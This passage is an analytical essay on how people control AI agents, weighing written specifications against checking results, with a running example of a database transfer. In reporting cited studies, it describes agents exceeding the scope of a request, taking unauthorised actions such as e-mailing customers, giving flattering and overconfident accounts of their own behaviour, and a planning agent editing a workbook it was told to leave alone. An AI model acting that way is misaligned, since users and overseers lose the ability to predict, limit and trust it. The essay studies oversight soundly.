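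Experience helps people predict what an AI will do, but perhaps slowly. In simulations in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), people revised their beliefs about an AI's accuracy in the right direction, but only about half as far as the evidence justified. Those beliefs strongly influenced what they delegated. Memory is also a poor guide. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) used 163,487 Reddit posts to identify 23 ways agents depart from users' expectations, such as exceeding the scope of a request. They also surveyed 73 experienced users, who often failed to recall the range of failures they had met until they saw concrete examples. Someone writing instructions from memory will probably miss some of the same failures.

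Simple behaviour is easier to learn. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (2026) found that participants whose understanding of an algorithm fully matched its design predicted its behaviour with 97.5 per cent accuracy. Participants usually struggled to find the right idea rather than to apply it. When the algorithm's rule was compact, came easily to mind and fitted what they expected it to do, 61 per cent came close to the right idea, compared with under 1 per cent otherwise. An agent that always asks before deleting anything has such a rule, at least for deletion. An agent that weighs each case on its merits may make better choices on average and still be harder to control, because its principal cannot tell which sentence would change its decision.

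A user can also predict the final output correctly but fail to predict an action they would object to. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) describes users who regretted delegating a task, even though the agent completed it correctly, because it took an action along the way that they would not have authorised. The manager may predict that she will get a clean customer list but not that the agent will e-mail 200 customers to confirm their phone numbers.

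#### Asking the agent

*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) tested whether a model's answer about what it will do predicts its behaviour. It gave models a description of a situation and compared their predictions with what they did. The correlation was 0.04, or almost zero. Models described how AI systems in general might behave, and gave a more flattering account when the question named them as the subject. Training a model on records of its own behaviour could improve its predictions, but it also changed the behaviour.

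Agents also overestimate their chances of success. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found that some agents predicted a 77 per cent success rate but achieved 22 per cent. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models estimated their chances on command-line tasks before starting, and overestimated them by 13 to 41 percentage points. If an agent is equally confident about the tasks it will complete and the ones it will fail, a principal cannot use its forecasts to tell them apart, even after correcting for a constant bias.

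A trial on a copy of the data does not rely on anyone's forecast, but it covers only the cases in the sample. If one customer record in 500 shares an e-mail address with another person's, a random sample of 50 has about a 10 per cent chance of including such a record. The manager would learn more by picking ten records that share an address and running both her merging rules on those.

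## Evaluating results and intervening

A trial on copied data shows the office manager some of the agent's results, and the real transfer shows her more. During the transfer, she can observe what the agent has done, compare it with what she wants, correct what doesn't match, and sometimes change her mind about what she wants. She has to see an error and recognise it before she can correct it. If she looks at 93 per cent of the records the agent gets wrong, recognises 93 per cent of the errors in them and can reverse 93 per cent of those, she corrects about 80 per cent of all errors, the rate assumed in the earlier example. If she can reverse only half of the errors she recognises, she corrects about 43 per cent.

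When a user changes her mind about what she wants, she judges the agent's work by a different standard. A specification written entirely in advance relies on her wanting the same thing after she sees the results as she did before.

### Wants that form on seeing results

Software engineers argued about this assumption long before there were AI agents. In *On the inevitable intertwining of specification and implementation*, Swartout and Balzer (1982) opposed the view that a specification should be complete before anyone starts to build. They argued that the available technology may force a change to the specification. For example, a programmer who uses an array (a block of storage) to build a stack (a list from which the last item added is the first to come off) may impose a maximum depth that nobody had specified. They also argued that building can suggest new features. A programmer who reuses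 an existing pattern-matching routine for a text editor's search command may discover that it handles wild cards (symbols that stand for any text) and add them to the specification.

Both could happen during the customer transfer. The manager may ask the agent to keep every phone number, then learn that the new system stores only one per customer. She may also learn that the system can label customers as inactive, which she prefers to archiving or deleting them. She could have avoided the first surprise by reading the documentation. The labels are harder to plan for because she had no reason to look for a feature she didn't know she wanted. So building can change a specification, though we can't tell from these examples how often it does.

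In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) observed people change what they wanted over a much shorter period. They asked nine practitioners experienced in building software on language models to write automatic checks for a model's output. The model had been told to pick out up to three well-known people, companies or other entities from each of 100 tweets, and not to extract hashtags. Participants used a tool called EvalGen, which suggested criteria and had them mark outputs as good or bad. For each criterion, GPT-4 wrote several candidate checks, and EvalGen kept the one that best matched the participant's marks.

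Marking the outputs changed what participants were looking for, which the researchers call "criteria drift". Five of the nine wanted to add criteria after seeing kinds of bad output they had not expected, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them at first rejected any answer that included something other than a proper noun, but later decided it was enough for most items to be proper nouns.

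The rule about hashtags looked complete until participants saw outputs that tested it. One participant, who was unsure about the rule, said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." If a tweet contained "#Nike", another participant wanted the model to leave Nike out altogether, while a third wanted "Nike" without the symbol. EvalGen gave both of them the same check, which searched for the hashtag character and so matched only the second preference. Marking more outputs would not have helped the participant who wanted Nike left out, because all the candidate checks were based on the same misreading.

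Participants in this small study spent at most 40 minutes with the tool, which is too short to show whether the manager's wants would still be changing after a week. The outputs also came from an old model, GPT-3.5-Turbo. Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria would settle if people had longer, because participants had adapted their criteria to the outputs in front of them, so new outputs could prompt new changes. They compare this with teachers who revise a marking scheme as they discover which mistakes students make.

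#### Learning or settling

Adding a criterion after seeing an unforeseen failure usually increases the principal's control, since she now has a wish she can act on. Relaxing a criterion is harder to interpret. The two participants who went from "all" to "most" may have realised that their first rule was too strict, or they may have lowered their standard to fit what the model produced. In the second case, the output would match their final wishes only because those wishes had changed. A different model might have led them to different wishes and left them equally satisfied.

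People can also hold on to a standard for too long. One participant twice marked an output as bad just to be consistent with earlier marks. A manager could guard against both mistakes by recording what she first wanted and why. If she then accepts one phone number per customer, she can check whether her reason for wanting every number still applies. A short note would be enough, and it would be useful even if the agent never saw it.

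Berry and Wing (1984) offer another explanation of why writing first and looking first can both work. They compared two successful ways of developing software, specifying a program before implementing it and building a prototype first. In both, the final implementation is the second time that people think carefully about the problem. Berry and Wing propose that this second round of thought may matter more than the other features of either method, though this is a hypothesis rather than a measured result. If it is right, some of the benefit of specifying comes from having thought about the task, and a manager could get much of that benefit from a trial run. She would get less of it from a specification that the agent wrote and she only skimmed.

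### What experienced developers do

Experienced programmers often do both. In *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025) observed 13 developers for 45 minutes each and surveyed another 99 between August and October 2025. All had worked professionally for at least three years. The observed developers brought their own tasks, used their usual tools and explained what they were doing as they worked. The title refers to vibe coding, which means trusting an agent's code without reviewing it carefully.

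Eleven of the 13 participants were creating new features, and all 11 controlled the design by writing a plan, revising one the agent had drafted, or having the agent polish theirs. Participants' largest prompts or plans had a median length of 189 words and ranged from 43 to 917. In the survey, 43 of the 99 respondents said that prompts needed clear context and explicit instructions. Twenty-eight described agents as suitable for following well-defined plans, and two described them as unsuitable. All seven who mentioned vague or open-ended tasks considered agents unsuitable for them.

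Nine of the same 13 people also carefully reviewed every change the agent made, by reading the changed lines, running tests, or trying out the program's interface by hand. Three others, who were working on unfamiliar tasks, did not necessarily read the code but watched the agent's decisions and the program's behaviour, and two of them rejected software packages that the agent tried to install. The last participant wrote the code himself and used the agent to explain an unfamiliar project. In the survey, 23 respondents considered agents unsuitable for producing finished code in one attempt without changes or checks, while five considered them suitable.

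Four of the observed developers show how much the combination varied:

| Task | Words in largest prompt or plan | Steps in it | Steps executed per prompt | Reviewed every change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Login system | 917 | 70 | 2.2 | No |
| Plan for a web app | 619 | 71 | 1.9 | Yes |
| Programming interface and tests | 125 | 9 | 5.0 | Yes |
| App showing file histories | 43 | 3 | 1.1 | Yes |

The two developers with plans of about 70 steps, which they had built with agents, never let an agent carry out more than six steps at a time. Across all 13 developers, the median was 1.8 steps per prompt. Running a 70-step plan all at once would have given each developer only one chance to evaluate the work, at the end. Dividing it gave them dozens of chances, with little to inspect or undo each time. They could also use the plan to check what each piece was supposed to achieve. The word count is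 the same either way, so it can't show whether a developer divided the work.

Prompt length may still be associated with control, because careful people tend to both write long prompts and review the results. Five of the six developers with the longest prompts or plans reviewed every change, compared with three of the six with the shortest. Thirteen people are too few to establish a pattern, but if it holds more widely, the effects of planning and review will be hard to separate, as they are with Spec Kit.

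Huang and colleagues recorded how developers tried to control agents, but did not measure whether they succeeded. They did not compare the finished software with that of developers who planned or checked less. They recruited survey respondents from people active in AI-related projects on GitHub, and only 6 per cent replied, so the survey probably overrepresents enthusiasts. Even so, all eight respondents who mentioned high-stakes or privacy-sensitive tasks said agents were unsuitable for them. Withholding a task from an agent is also a form of control, and it requires no specification or review.

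### Approving less and interrupting more

Larger samples show how supervision changes as people gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses the use of Claude Code, its coding agent, which by default asks the user to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, while users who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9 per cent of turns (a turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops), compared with 5 per cent among users with about ten sessions.

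Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users oversee the agent. New users inspect each action before it happens, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but some of the extra interruptions may be the same corrections that new users make by refusing to approve a proposed command. Users who approve everything automatically have to interrupt instead.

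The data are observational and don't show that experienced users got better results. Anthropic notes that these users may attempt harder tasks, which would need more human input, and that the default settings push beginners towards approving each action. People who keep using the tool for hundreds of sessions may also have differed, even at the start, from those who gave up.

Anthropic also found that, among its own staff, the agent's success rate on the most challenging tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The models and the product changed over those months too, so the fall doesn't show that staff became better supervisors. Counting interventions would also be a poor substitute for counting words. A person may intervene rarely because the agent is doing well, because her instructions were good,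 or because she has stopped looking.

The reasons people interrupt an agent give a rough idea of how often they revise their goals in the middle of a turn. Claude classified 500,000 interruptions for Anthropic. The most common reason, at 32 per cent, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. Another 17 per cent came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and only 5 per cent were to change the requirements. People may change their minds more often than this, because the median turn lasted about 45 seconds and a user could usually wait for the agent to finish before asking for something else. The longest turns leave more to undo, and their 99.9th percentile length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

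### Paying before or paying after

What to settle in a specification and what to judge later depends partly on cost, and legal scholars have studied a similar choice. Legislators fix the content of a rule, such as a speed limit, before people act. Courts supply much of the content of a standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, when they judge what someone has done. Kaplow (1992) argues in *Rules Versus Standards* that rules usually cost more to create, while standards tend to cost more to interpret and apply. People are also more likely to follow a rule if they can cheaply find out what it requires.

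Whether to write a rule in advance therefore depends largely on how often the choice comes up. Suppose the manager needs an hour to decide on a rule for customers with two phone numbers, and two minutes to judge each case herself after the transfer. If the agent applies the rule as well as she would, without taking any of her time, the rule saves her time once there are more than 30 such customers. She should write the rule if there are 400 of them, but judge each case herself if there are only ten.

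Kaplow also distinguishes when a decision is made from how detailed it is. A legislature can settle a matter early with a simple rule, or a court can settle it later after weighing a dozen factors. Similarly, the manager can settle a choice in advance with three words, "Never delete anything", but might spend an afternoon reviewing a single disputed record.

In *A Model of the Optimal Complexity of Legal Rules* (1995), Kaplow adds that complex rules allow better control of behaviour because they can treat different kinds of conduct differently. But they take more effort to understand, and some people will choose not to learn them. An agent can read a long instruction in seconds, but complexity still has a drawback if adding requirements makes the agent follow each one less reliably, as Yang and colleagues found with older models.

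The comparison with law is weaker for standards. A driver has a reason to predict what a court will call reasonable, because the court can fine her. An agent faces no such penalty, so telling it to "use good judgement" works only as far as its training and the available context lead it to do what the principal would later approve.

#### When better checking justifies writing less

Contracts raise the same issue between two parties. Scott and Triantis (2006), in *Anticipating Litigation in Contract Design*, divide the costs of a contract into a front end, when the parties write it, and a back end, when they enforce it in court. Precise terms put more of the cost at the front. Vague terms, such as a promise to use "best efforts", put more at the back, because the proxies, the facts that stand in for good performance, are not chosen until litigation. Scott and Triantis conclude that parties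 who can make litigation more cost-effective should use vague terms more often, which helps explain why commercial contracts contain so many.

Applied to agents, this means that someone with good ways of checking results should write less. A small calculation, again with invented figures, shows the consequence. Suppose the manager spends s hours on the specification, mistakes would take L hours to repair if she wrote nothing, and k describes how quickly writing reduces that figure. Her total cost in hours is

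T = s + L·e^(−ks)

As she writes more, the first term rises and the second falls more and more slowly. If kL is greater than 1, the total is lowest at s = ln(kL)/k. With L = 20 and k = 0.5, the minimum is 6.6 hours, made up of 4.6 hours of writing and 2 hours of expected repairs.

Now suppose she gets a program that compares the two databases and catches problems while they are still small, so that L falls from 20 to 4. Her best choice is then to write for 1.4 hours, less than a third as long as before, and she can still expect 2 hours of repairs. The program is worth having if setting it up and using it take less than about 3.2 hours. It would be wrong to conclude from her shorter writing time that she had given up most of her control.

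This theory describes what people should weigh up, but few may do so in practice. Thomas (2023), in *Rational Contract Design*, accepts that the idea is intuitive and insightful but objects that it ignores how negotiations usually work and is virtually unknown among practising lawyers. The objection about negotiation matters less for someone delegating to an agent, since she doesn't have to bargain with it and often both writes the instructions and deals with the results herself. In a company, though, one employee may write the instructions and another may have to restore the lost records, so the first has little reason to spend an extra hour on the instructions.

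#### A U-shaped cost curve

Stack Overflow's *The right amount of spec for agentic development* (2026), an article from the technology publisher O'Reilly, applies similar reasoning to coding agents. It argues that a brief prompt seems to save effort until someone has to review the output, clarify the request and repeat the process, while a full formal specification takes a lot of work to write. Total effort therefore follows a U-shaped curve, with the lowest point somewhere in the middle. The article's charts of "relative total cost" illustrate this argument but are not evidence for it, because the article reports no measurements.

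The argument is reasonable, and the formula above produces the same U shape for many values, but not all. With k = 0.5, if mistakes would take less than two hours to repair, the total rises from the first minute of writing, so it is lowest with no specification. The useful question is where the lowest point falls, which a chart without data can't show.

O'Reilly's article does describe how the lowest point should move. It recommends more specification for predictable work such as data transformations, which are easy to constrain and test, and for chains of agents in which each relies on the previous agent's output. For exploratory work, it recommends specifying boundaries and leaving outcomes open. The customer transfer is mostly a data transformation, so on this account the manager should write more for it than for a search for new markets. She should also delete old plans, because an agent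 given them alongside current ones may try to follow both.

### Where checking afterwards fails

Some mistakes can't be corrected, and for these the defenders of advance specification have a strong argument. A manager whose agent has deleted the only copy of the payment histories can see that the result isn't what she wanted, but she can't undo it. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8 per cent of the actions agents take through its public interface appear irreversible, such as sending an e-mail to a customer. This figure counts actions without weighting them by their stakes. At that rate, a job with 500 actions would contain four irreversible ones on average, and one of them might matter more than all the rest together.

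Whether an action can be reversed sometimes depends on preparation. A backup lets the manager undo a deletion, and a mail system that holds messages for an hour gives her time to cancel them. She has to arrange these before the work begins, so even a manager who relies on intervention must think ahead about what she might need to reverse.

Checking results can also miss changes in places where nobody thinks to look. In the study of 13 developers, eight said that agents might do more than they had asked, for example by creating extra files, rewriting whole sections of code or installing unnecessary packages. Developers can often see such additions in a list of changes, but the office manager has no such list of everything an agent does in her company's e-mail, files and database. If the agent gives a former employee access to payment histories while copying permissions, the customer records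 will still look perfect. An instruction not to grant access to anyone outside a named list covers that case even if she never thinks to check the permissions, provided the agent obeys it.

Large results can also take a long time to check. At ten seconds per record, the manager would need almost 24 hours to read all 8,600 transferred records. Anthropic found signs that people supervise less closely as tasks get harder. Claude, which classified the actions, found some form of human involvement in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks and 67 per cent on complex ones. Both figures are upper bounds, because Claude sometimes reported involvement where there was none. Approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and complex tasks may also come more often from experienced users who choose to approve less.

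Having enough time does not help a principal who lacks the expertise to judge the agent's work. Software is unusually easy to check, since people can run it and see whether it works. Anthropic points out that in law, medicine or finance, verifying an agent's output may take considerable effort, and sometimes the same expertise as producing it. The developers who did not systematically read the agent's code were all working outside their own field. They may have needed the agent's help more than the others did, but they were also less able to judge its code.

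Mistakes that look like success are the hardest to catch. An agent can attach hundreds of orders to the wrong people and still produce a tidy customer list, a correct total and a confident summary. If the manager checks only the summary, a polished result may make her less suspicious. Specifying the task in advance helps if it makes her decide which facts would count as evidence, such as whether 50 randomly chosen orders still belong to the right customers.

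#### A standard to check against

The manager can evaluate a result by comparing it with the specification, which records what she wanted before she saw a plausible result that could influence her. Parts of the specification can also become automatic tests. O'Reilly's article emphasises that a test checks the same condition every time, whereas a human reviewer may be tired or rushed. A test that compares order totals will work as well when the agent transfers the last batch of records on a Friday evening as it did on Monday.

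But a standard written in advance can contain the same mistake as the instructions. If the manager tells the agent to merge all entries that share an e-mail address, she may also write a test that no address appears twice. The married couple in the earlier example would then become one customer, and the test would pass. According to O'Reilly's article, such failures are especially hard to diagnose because the work is coherent and the fault lies in the specification. A person who looked at the merged record would probably notice the two first names.

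Shankar and colleagues tested how reliably written standards catch bad results by comparing EvalGen with an automatic system called SPADE on two tasks, using outputs that two of the researchers had marked by hand. For product descriptions, SPADE wrote nine checks, which caught 49 per cent of the bad outputs. EvalGen, for which the researchers chose the criteria, caught 73 per cent with four checks. Both sets wrongly rejected 39 per cent of the good outputs. Because the same researchers marked the outputs and chose the criteria, the comparison probably overstates EvalGen's advantage.

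On the other task, extracting information from transcripts of doctors' calls with patients, both systems' checks caught only a third of the bad outputs. A principal who relied on those checks alone would have accepted the other two-thirds, with a written standard to justify doing so.

### One case for each approach

Suppose the manager asks the agent to e-mail 3,000 customers about the new system, leaving out those who have asked not to be contacted. In the earlier figures for a consequential choice, the stake is 50, and the agent matches her wishes 60 per cent of the time without an instruction and 95 per cent with one. The instruction to leave those customers out therefore reduces her expected loss from 20 to 2.5. If she doesn't give it and checks the sent messages afterwards, her expected loss stays at 20 even if she spots every error, because she can't recall an e-mail that people have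 already read.

She could also have the mail system hold the messages until she has approved the list of recipients. This check works only because it happens before the messages are sent, which cannot be undone. If she catches 80 per cent of errors in the list, her expected loss is 4 without an instruction and 0.5 with one. The instruction alone is still better than the check alone, but using both is far better than using either.

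Evaluating results works better than specifying the task in full when the manager asks for a page on which sales staff can look up a customer. She doesn't know which details the staff need, and they won't know until they try the page. Suppose that interviewing them and writing a full description would take three hours and give her a 70 per cent chance of an acceptable page. Alternatively, the agent can build a version from a one-line request, and the staff can try it and say what is wrong. If each round takes 20 minutes and has a 50 per cent chance of producing an acceptable page, she has a 94 per cent chance of getting one within four rounds. If she stops after four rounds at most, she will need less than 40 minutes on average.

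The second method works here because the staff can discard a bad page without losing anything and can recognise a good one, much as participants could when choosing among suggested images. If they had to use a page for a month before they could judge it, four rounds would take four months, and three hours of interviews would be short by comparison.

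## Why specifying can feel like control

The office manager's staff can try out a lookup page in minutes, but she will need longer to find out how much her instructions shaped a database transfer. Until then, she can judge her control mostly by how much in control she feels. Writing a plan and watching the agent tick off its steps could easily give her that feeling. Böckeler suspected that spec-driven tools can create a "false sense of control". An experiment with spreadsheet users shows how a planning stage affected both their sense of control and the work they produced.

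### A planning stage for spreadsheets

In *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026) compared two versions of an agent that builds and edits Excel workbooks. In Act Mode, the agent starts work as soon as it receives a request. In Plan Mode, it first reads the workbook, asks about anything ambiguous, and proposes a plan of up to seven one-sentence steps. It changes the workbook only after the user presses a button to execute the plan. Before that, she can ask for changes to the plan in the chat, or edit, add, delete and reorder the steps herself. She can also execute only the first few steps and look at the result.

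Twenty-four regular spreadsheet users each did one task in each mode. Half created workbooks from scratch (a household budget and a personal schedule), and the other half searched a dataset to choose a holiday and a film. Each task was meant to take about 15 minutes.

| Average per task | Plan Mode | Act Mode |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 10.4 minutes | 8.8 minutes |
| Conversation turns | 5.3 | 3.6 |
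| Turns spent refining the workbook | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| Distinct requirements stated | 6.5 | 6.4 |
| Further details about a requirement | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| Text generated by the model | 11,000 tokens | 17,000 tokens |

Planning mainly led people to say what they wanted earlier. In Plan Mode, the agent asked 99 questions and participants answered 88 of them. These answers supplied 44 per cent of their requirements. Only 14 per cent of requirements came after participants had seen the agent's edits, compared with about 41 per cent in Act Mode. Participants stated almost the same number of distinct requirements in both modes, but planning led them to give more detail about each one.

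The extra detail made little difference to the workbooks. For the holiday and film tasks, participants filtered or sorted by a median of 4.5 columns with planning and 5 without. Budgets contained a median of 9 features (such as a category of expenses) with planning and 10.5 without, and schedules contained a median of 3 with planning and 4.5 without. Twenty-two participants were very satisfied with the workbook they made in Plan Mode, and 23 with the one they made in Act Mode.

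Yet when asked to compare the two modes directly, participants favoured planning on almost every question, including which one they could steer better towards their goals. Only 2 of the 24 had edited the plan in the interface, but 14 spoke well of being able to edit or rearrange its steps.

### What similar workbooks leave open

Planning seems to have given people more than a feeling of control, because it also reduced the number of refining turns they needed by 0.8 per task. That matters little when a task takes ten minutes. But if each revision took the agent half an hour, the same reduction would save 24 minutes, while the agent's questions might still take only a few minutes to answer. Results from short tasks may therefore understate the benefit of planning, and participants preferred planning more strongly on the two tasks that took them longer. The fall in tokens is harder to interpret,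 because some of it may come from the agent building less. Budgets had a median of 4.5 tables with planning and 10.5 without it.

Fewer refinements could mean that the first version was closer to what people wanted, or that they were more willing to accept whatever they got. Fourteen participants executed the first plan without changing it. Kumar and colleagues raise the possibility of automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's suggestions. If so, the agent's questions and plan may have determined what people thought about, and their answers filled in the details.

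The similarity of the workbooks is also weak evidence that planning added no control. The researchers counted features, but control depends on whether the features match what a particular person wants. Two people with opposite priorities could both have budgets with nine features. Nobody did the same task in both modes, so the study cannot show how planning would have changed any one person's budget. The medians rest on few workbooks, about twelve for each column figure and about six for each budget or schedule figure. The researchers found no notable difference between the outputs, but they did not test whether they were equivalent.

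Kumar and colleagues suggest two reasons why the answers to the agent's questions made so little difference. The agent may have asked about things users would have mentioned later, while refining the workbook. In that case, users had the same control in both modes, but planning let them use it sooner. Or the agent may have asked about things it would have done without being told, so the answers changed nothing. A participant could feel equally well consulted in both cases.

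Other aspects of the study may have raised the ratings for planning. The tutorial for Plan Mode demonstrated its buttons and panels, while the one for Act Mode had none to show. Almost all the participants were new to spreadsheet agents. The researchers work at Microsoft, which has since released Plan Mode in Excel.

Planning also did not suit everyone. The nine participants who stated the most requirements at the start of their tasks enjoyed Act Mode more. One participant said that if she had to plan, she "might as well just do that" herself.

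### Choices and settings that do nothing

Psychologists have long studied whether people feel in control of things they cannot influence. In the best-known example, Ellen Langer reported in 1975 that people who had chosen their own lottery ticket were more reluctant to sell or exchange it than people who had received one at random (Klusowski, Small and Simmons, 2021, *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control*). Many researchers took this to mean that choosing a ticket makes people feel more likely to win.

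Klusowski and colleagues point out that Langer's tickets showed different football players, letters or symbols, so people who chose may simply have liked their ticket more. They may also have expected to feel more regret if they gave up a ticket they had picked and it then won. Both could be true even if they didn't think their ticket had a better chance of winning.

The researchers then ran 17 experiments of their own with 10,825 people. In one, participants either picked three numbers from one to six or received three at random, and won 20 cents if the computer drew one of them. On a nine-point scale, those who chose rated their chance of winning at 5.49 on average, and the others rated theirs at 5.45. In another experiment, participants had 50 cents to bet on a single number, and both groups bet 21 cents on average. Across the 17 experiments, having a choice rarely made people feel more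 likely to get a good outcome unless it improved their chances.

When choosing did seem to raise confidence, the researchers traced the effect to beliefs people already held. Suppose some participants think the middle ticket of three is lucky. Those who can choose will take it and report a better chance of winning, but most of those who receive a ticket at random will get a different one. The participants who could choose will be more confident on average, even though choosing didn't change anyone's beliefs.

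If specifying works in a similar way, people may be misled by their existing beliefs about agents rather than by the act of writing. A manager who already believes that agents follow long instructions faithfully may write long instructions and feel confident about them until she learns how often the agent complies. The comparison is limited because a lottery player cannot affect the draw, while most instructions have at least some chance of working.

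Control settings in software are a closer parallel, since users expect them to do something and often cannot check whether they do. In *The Illusion of Control*, a study of social media feeds, Vaccaro and colleagues (2018) found that people were more satisfied when a feed had control settings, whether or not the settings worked. One slider supposedly adjusted how popular the posts were but actually put the feed in random order.

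A larger follow-up found a much weaker effect. Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025), in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, gave 762 American adults a Twitter feed with a working slider, a fake one or none. The fake slider raised satisfaction only slightly, and only among people who used it. The researchers considered whether people value being able to take control even if they never do so, but the results did not support this. They favour the explanation that people who expect the slider to improve the feed are more likely to use it and then to believe that it worked. Like the explanation for the lottery tickets, this one begins with a belief people already hold.

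The result for unused sliders seems to conflict with the praise 14 people gave the editable plan, but the two studies measured different things. Hsu and colleagues asked people to rate a feed, whereas the spreadsheet users were discussing a feature in front of the researcher who had just demonstrated it. Some of their praise may have been a response to the demonstration.

Vaccaro and colleagues also found that people often took responsibility when a feed did not match their expectations, even if the feed was random. Someone who delegates to an agent could easily do the same. If the manager finds that the agent ignored her rule about payment histories, she may blame her wording and write a longer rule. She would then put in more effort after each failure without learning whether the agent responds to that kind of rule.

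### Less effort, and mixed feelings about control

If people judged their control by how hard they had worked, an interface that saved effort would make them feel less in control. Mallavarapu and Gu (2026) tested such an interface, DimSteer, with 16 people revising short texts. DimSteer has a language model write 30 versions of a text, finds the main ways they differ, and turns these into sliders with labels such as "Formality" or "Urgency". Each participant revised the same texts both with the sliders and by writing prompts.

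The sliders made the work much easier. On a seven-point scale, the median effort rating fell from 6 with prompts to 2 with sliders, and the average time per task fell from 5.7 to 3.2 minutes. Participants thought they had succeeded equally well with both. But when they had to choose which interface made them feel more in control, nine picked the sliders and seven picked prompts.

The people who preferred prompts valued being able to ask for anything. One wrote, "I have the freedom to explain what exactly I want." The study made prompts look better here, because in one condition participants had to rely on the sliders, although the full version of DimSteer also accepts written instructions. Those who preferred the sliders liked not having to think of the right change themselves, and 15 of the 16 participants said they would not have thought to ask for the changes the sliders offered. Sixteen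 people are too few to rule out a moderate preference either way, but the large fall in effort clearly did not produce an equally large fall in how much control people felt.

In a study of e-mail, effort and felt control fell together. Miura, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Supporting Formal Email Exchange by Answering AI-Generated Questions*, asked 12 people in Japan to reply to formal e-mails in three ways: writing the reply themselves, prompting an AI to draft it, or answering multiple-choice questions that the AI generated from the incoming e-mail and then used to draft a reply. Answering questions took less typing than writing prompts and lightened the workload. People also felt less in control of the content when answering questions than with either of the other methods.

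Other people rated the replies for politeness, readability and how well they dealt with the sender's requests. On a seven-point scale, the average was about 5.7 for both AI methods and 4.9 for replies written by hand. Participants felt more in control when writing by hand than when answering questions, but their handwritten replies got lower ratings. The ratings measure how well a reply would suit its recipient, and a suitable reply may not say what the writer wanted to say.

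In a five-day field study, eight people used the question-based tool for their own e-mail. Three felt less in control, and one of them said his role had changed from author to editor. The other five noticed no change, which some of them attributed to reading each draft carefully or replacing words they would not normally use.

People who answered an agent's questions felt less in control in the e-mail study but better able to steer the agent in the spreadsheet study. The most likely explanation is that the spreadsheet users were comparing the questions with an agent that started work without asking anything, while the e-mail users were comparing them with writing their own words. If the office manager moves from dictating every step to answering five questions, she may feel she has lost control, even if the questions cover everything she cares about.

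People can lose the feeling of control even when they keep control of the outcome. *Will Code Remain a Relevant User Interface for End-User Programming* (Sarkar, 2023) distinguishes control from agency, the feeling of being the one who acts. It cites experiments in which software helped people move a mouse pointer to a target. Beyond a certain amount of help, people felt less agency, even though they still decided where the pointer ended up.

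### Options that go unused

The 22 people who never edited the plan in the interface may have been right to feel that they could. The system that gives a principal control, in Chin and colleagues' sense, can include an option she never needs. A driver who doesn't brake on an empty road still controls the car's speed if the brakes work. Whether an unused option gives real control depends on what would have happened if the person had used it.

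How often people use an option is a poor measure of how much control it gives them. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the agent's plan for the old database matches the manager's wishes 60 per cent of the time. If she reads the plan and spots 80 per cent of the mismatches, and the agent follows 95 per cent of her corrections, her expected loss falls from 20 to 4.8. But in 60 runs out of 100 the plan is already right, so she leaves it alone and would see the same result if the editing feature did nothing.

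The figure of two people in 24 also understates how many used their power over the plan. Ten changed the first plan, mostly by asking in the chat, and six executed only part of a plan. People who can change a step by asking in the chat have little need to edit it by hand.

Plan Mode gave users at least one real option, whether or not they used it. In early trials, Kumar and colleagues gave a single agent instructions for both planning and execution, and it sometimes tried to edit the spreadsheet during planning. They then split the work between two agents and gave the planning agent no editing tools. A user who disliked the plan could therefore leave with her workbook unchanged, without relying on the agent to obey an instruction.

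It is less clear that the option to edit the plan gives users control. Only two plans were edited, too few to show how reliably the agent follows changes. The plans also left out low-level details, so a user might approve one without seeing a choice she would have objected to. In the customer transfer, a step such as "Move all customer records to the new system" leaves out who will be able to see payment histories. The manager could add a step about access if she thought of it, but being able to edit the plan does not help her notice the omission.

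People's sense of control should be a better guide to their actual control when they can see what their choices do. McDonald and Gonzalez (2025), in *Controllable Complementarity*, had 116 people play a cooking game with an AI partner. In some rounds, players chose whether to encourage or discourage two of the partner's behaviours, such as delivering dishes. In others, they could see the settings but not change them, or could not see them at all. Even after the researchers adjusted for score, players rated the partner as more effective when they had chosen its settings. Part of this may be that choosing the settings made the partner seem more effective without improving the results, although players may also have had preferences about how to work together that the score did not measure.

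But the players rated the partner lower when they thought it had not followed the settings, and the effect was stronger when they had chosen the settings themselves. They could watch what the partner did throughout the round. The DimSteer users also looked for evidence, and 13 of the 16 used a view that highlighted what each change had done to the text.

The office manager gets this kind of feedback on only some of her choices. She will see at once whether the summary report has one row per table and whether the dates are in the right format. If both are right, she may reasonably conclude that the agent follows her instructions about reports and dates, but she may also come to feel in control of the whole transfer. She can't see from the report whether the agent followed her rule about payment histories. She would have to check by logging in as an employee who should not have access and trying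 to open one.

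## Measuring control directly

Logging in as an employee tests only one rule. To judge her control over the whole transfer, the manager needs a measure that covers many choices and shows how much her wishes affected each one. Political scientists have worked on a similar problem for decades, because legislatures also delegate work, largely in writing, to government agencies. One of the field's best-known measures is the length of the text.

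### Counting words in laws

John Huber and Charles Shipan used this measure in *Deliberate Discretion?* (2002). Their reasoning resembles the case for spec-driven development. A legislature can pass a short law and let an agency's experts fill in the details if it trusts the agency. Otherwise, it will want to write the details itself, which takes more words. A longer law on the same subject should therefore leave the agency less discretion, meaning freedom to decide policy.

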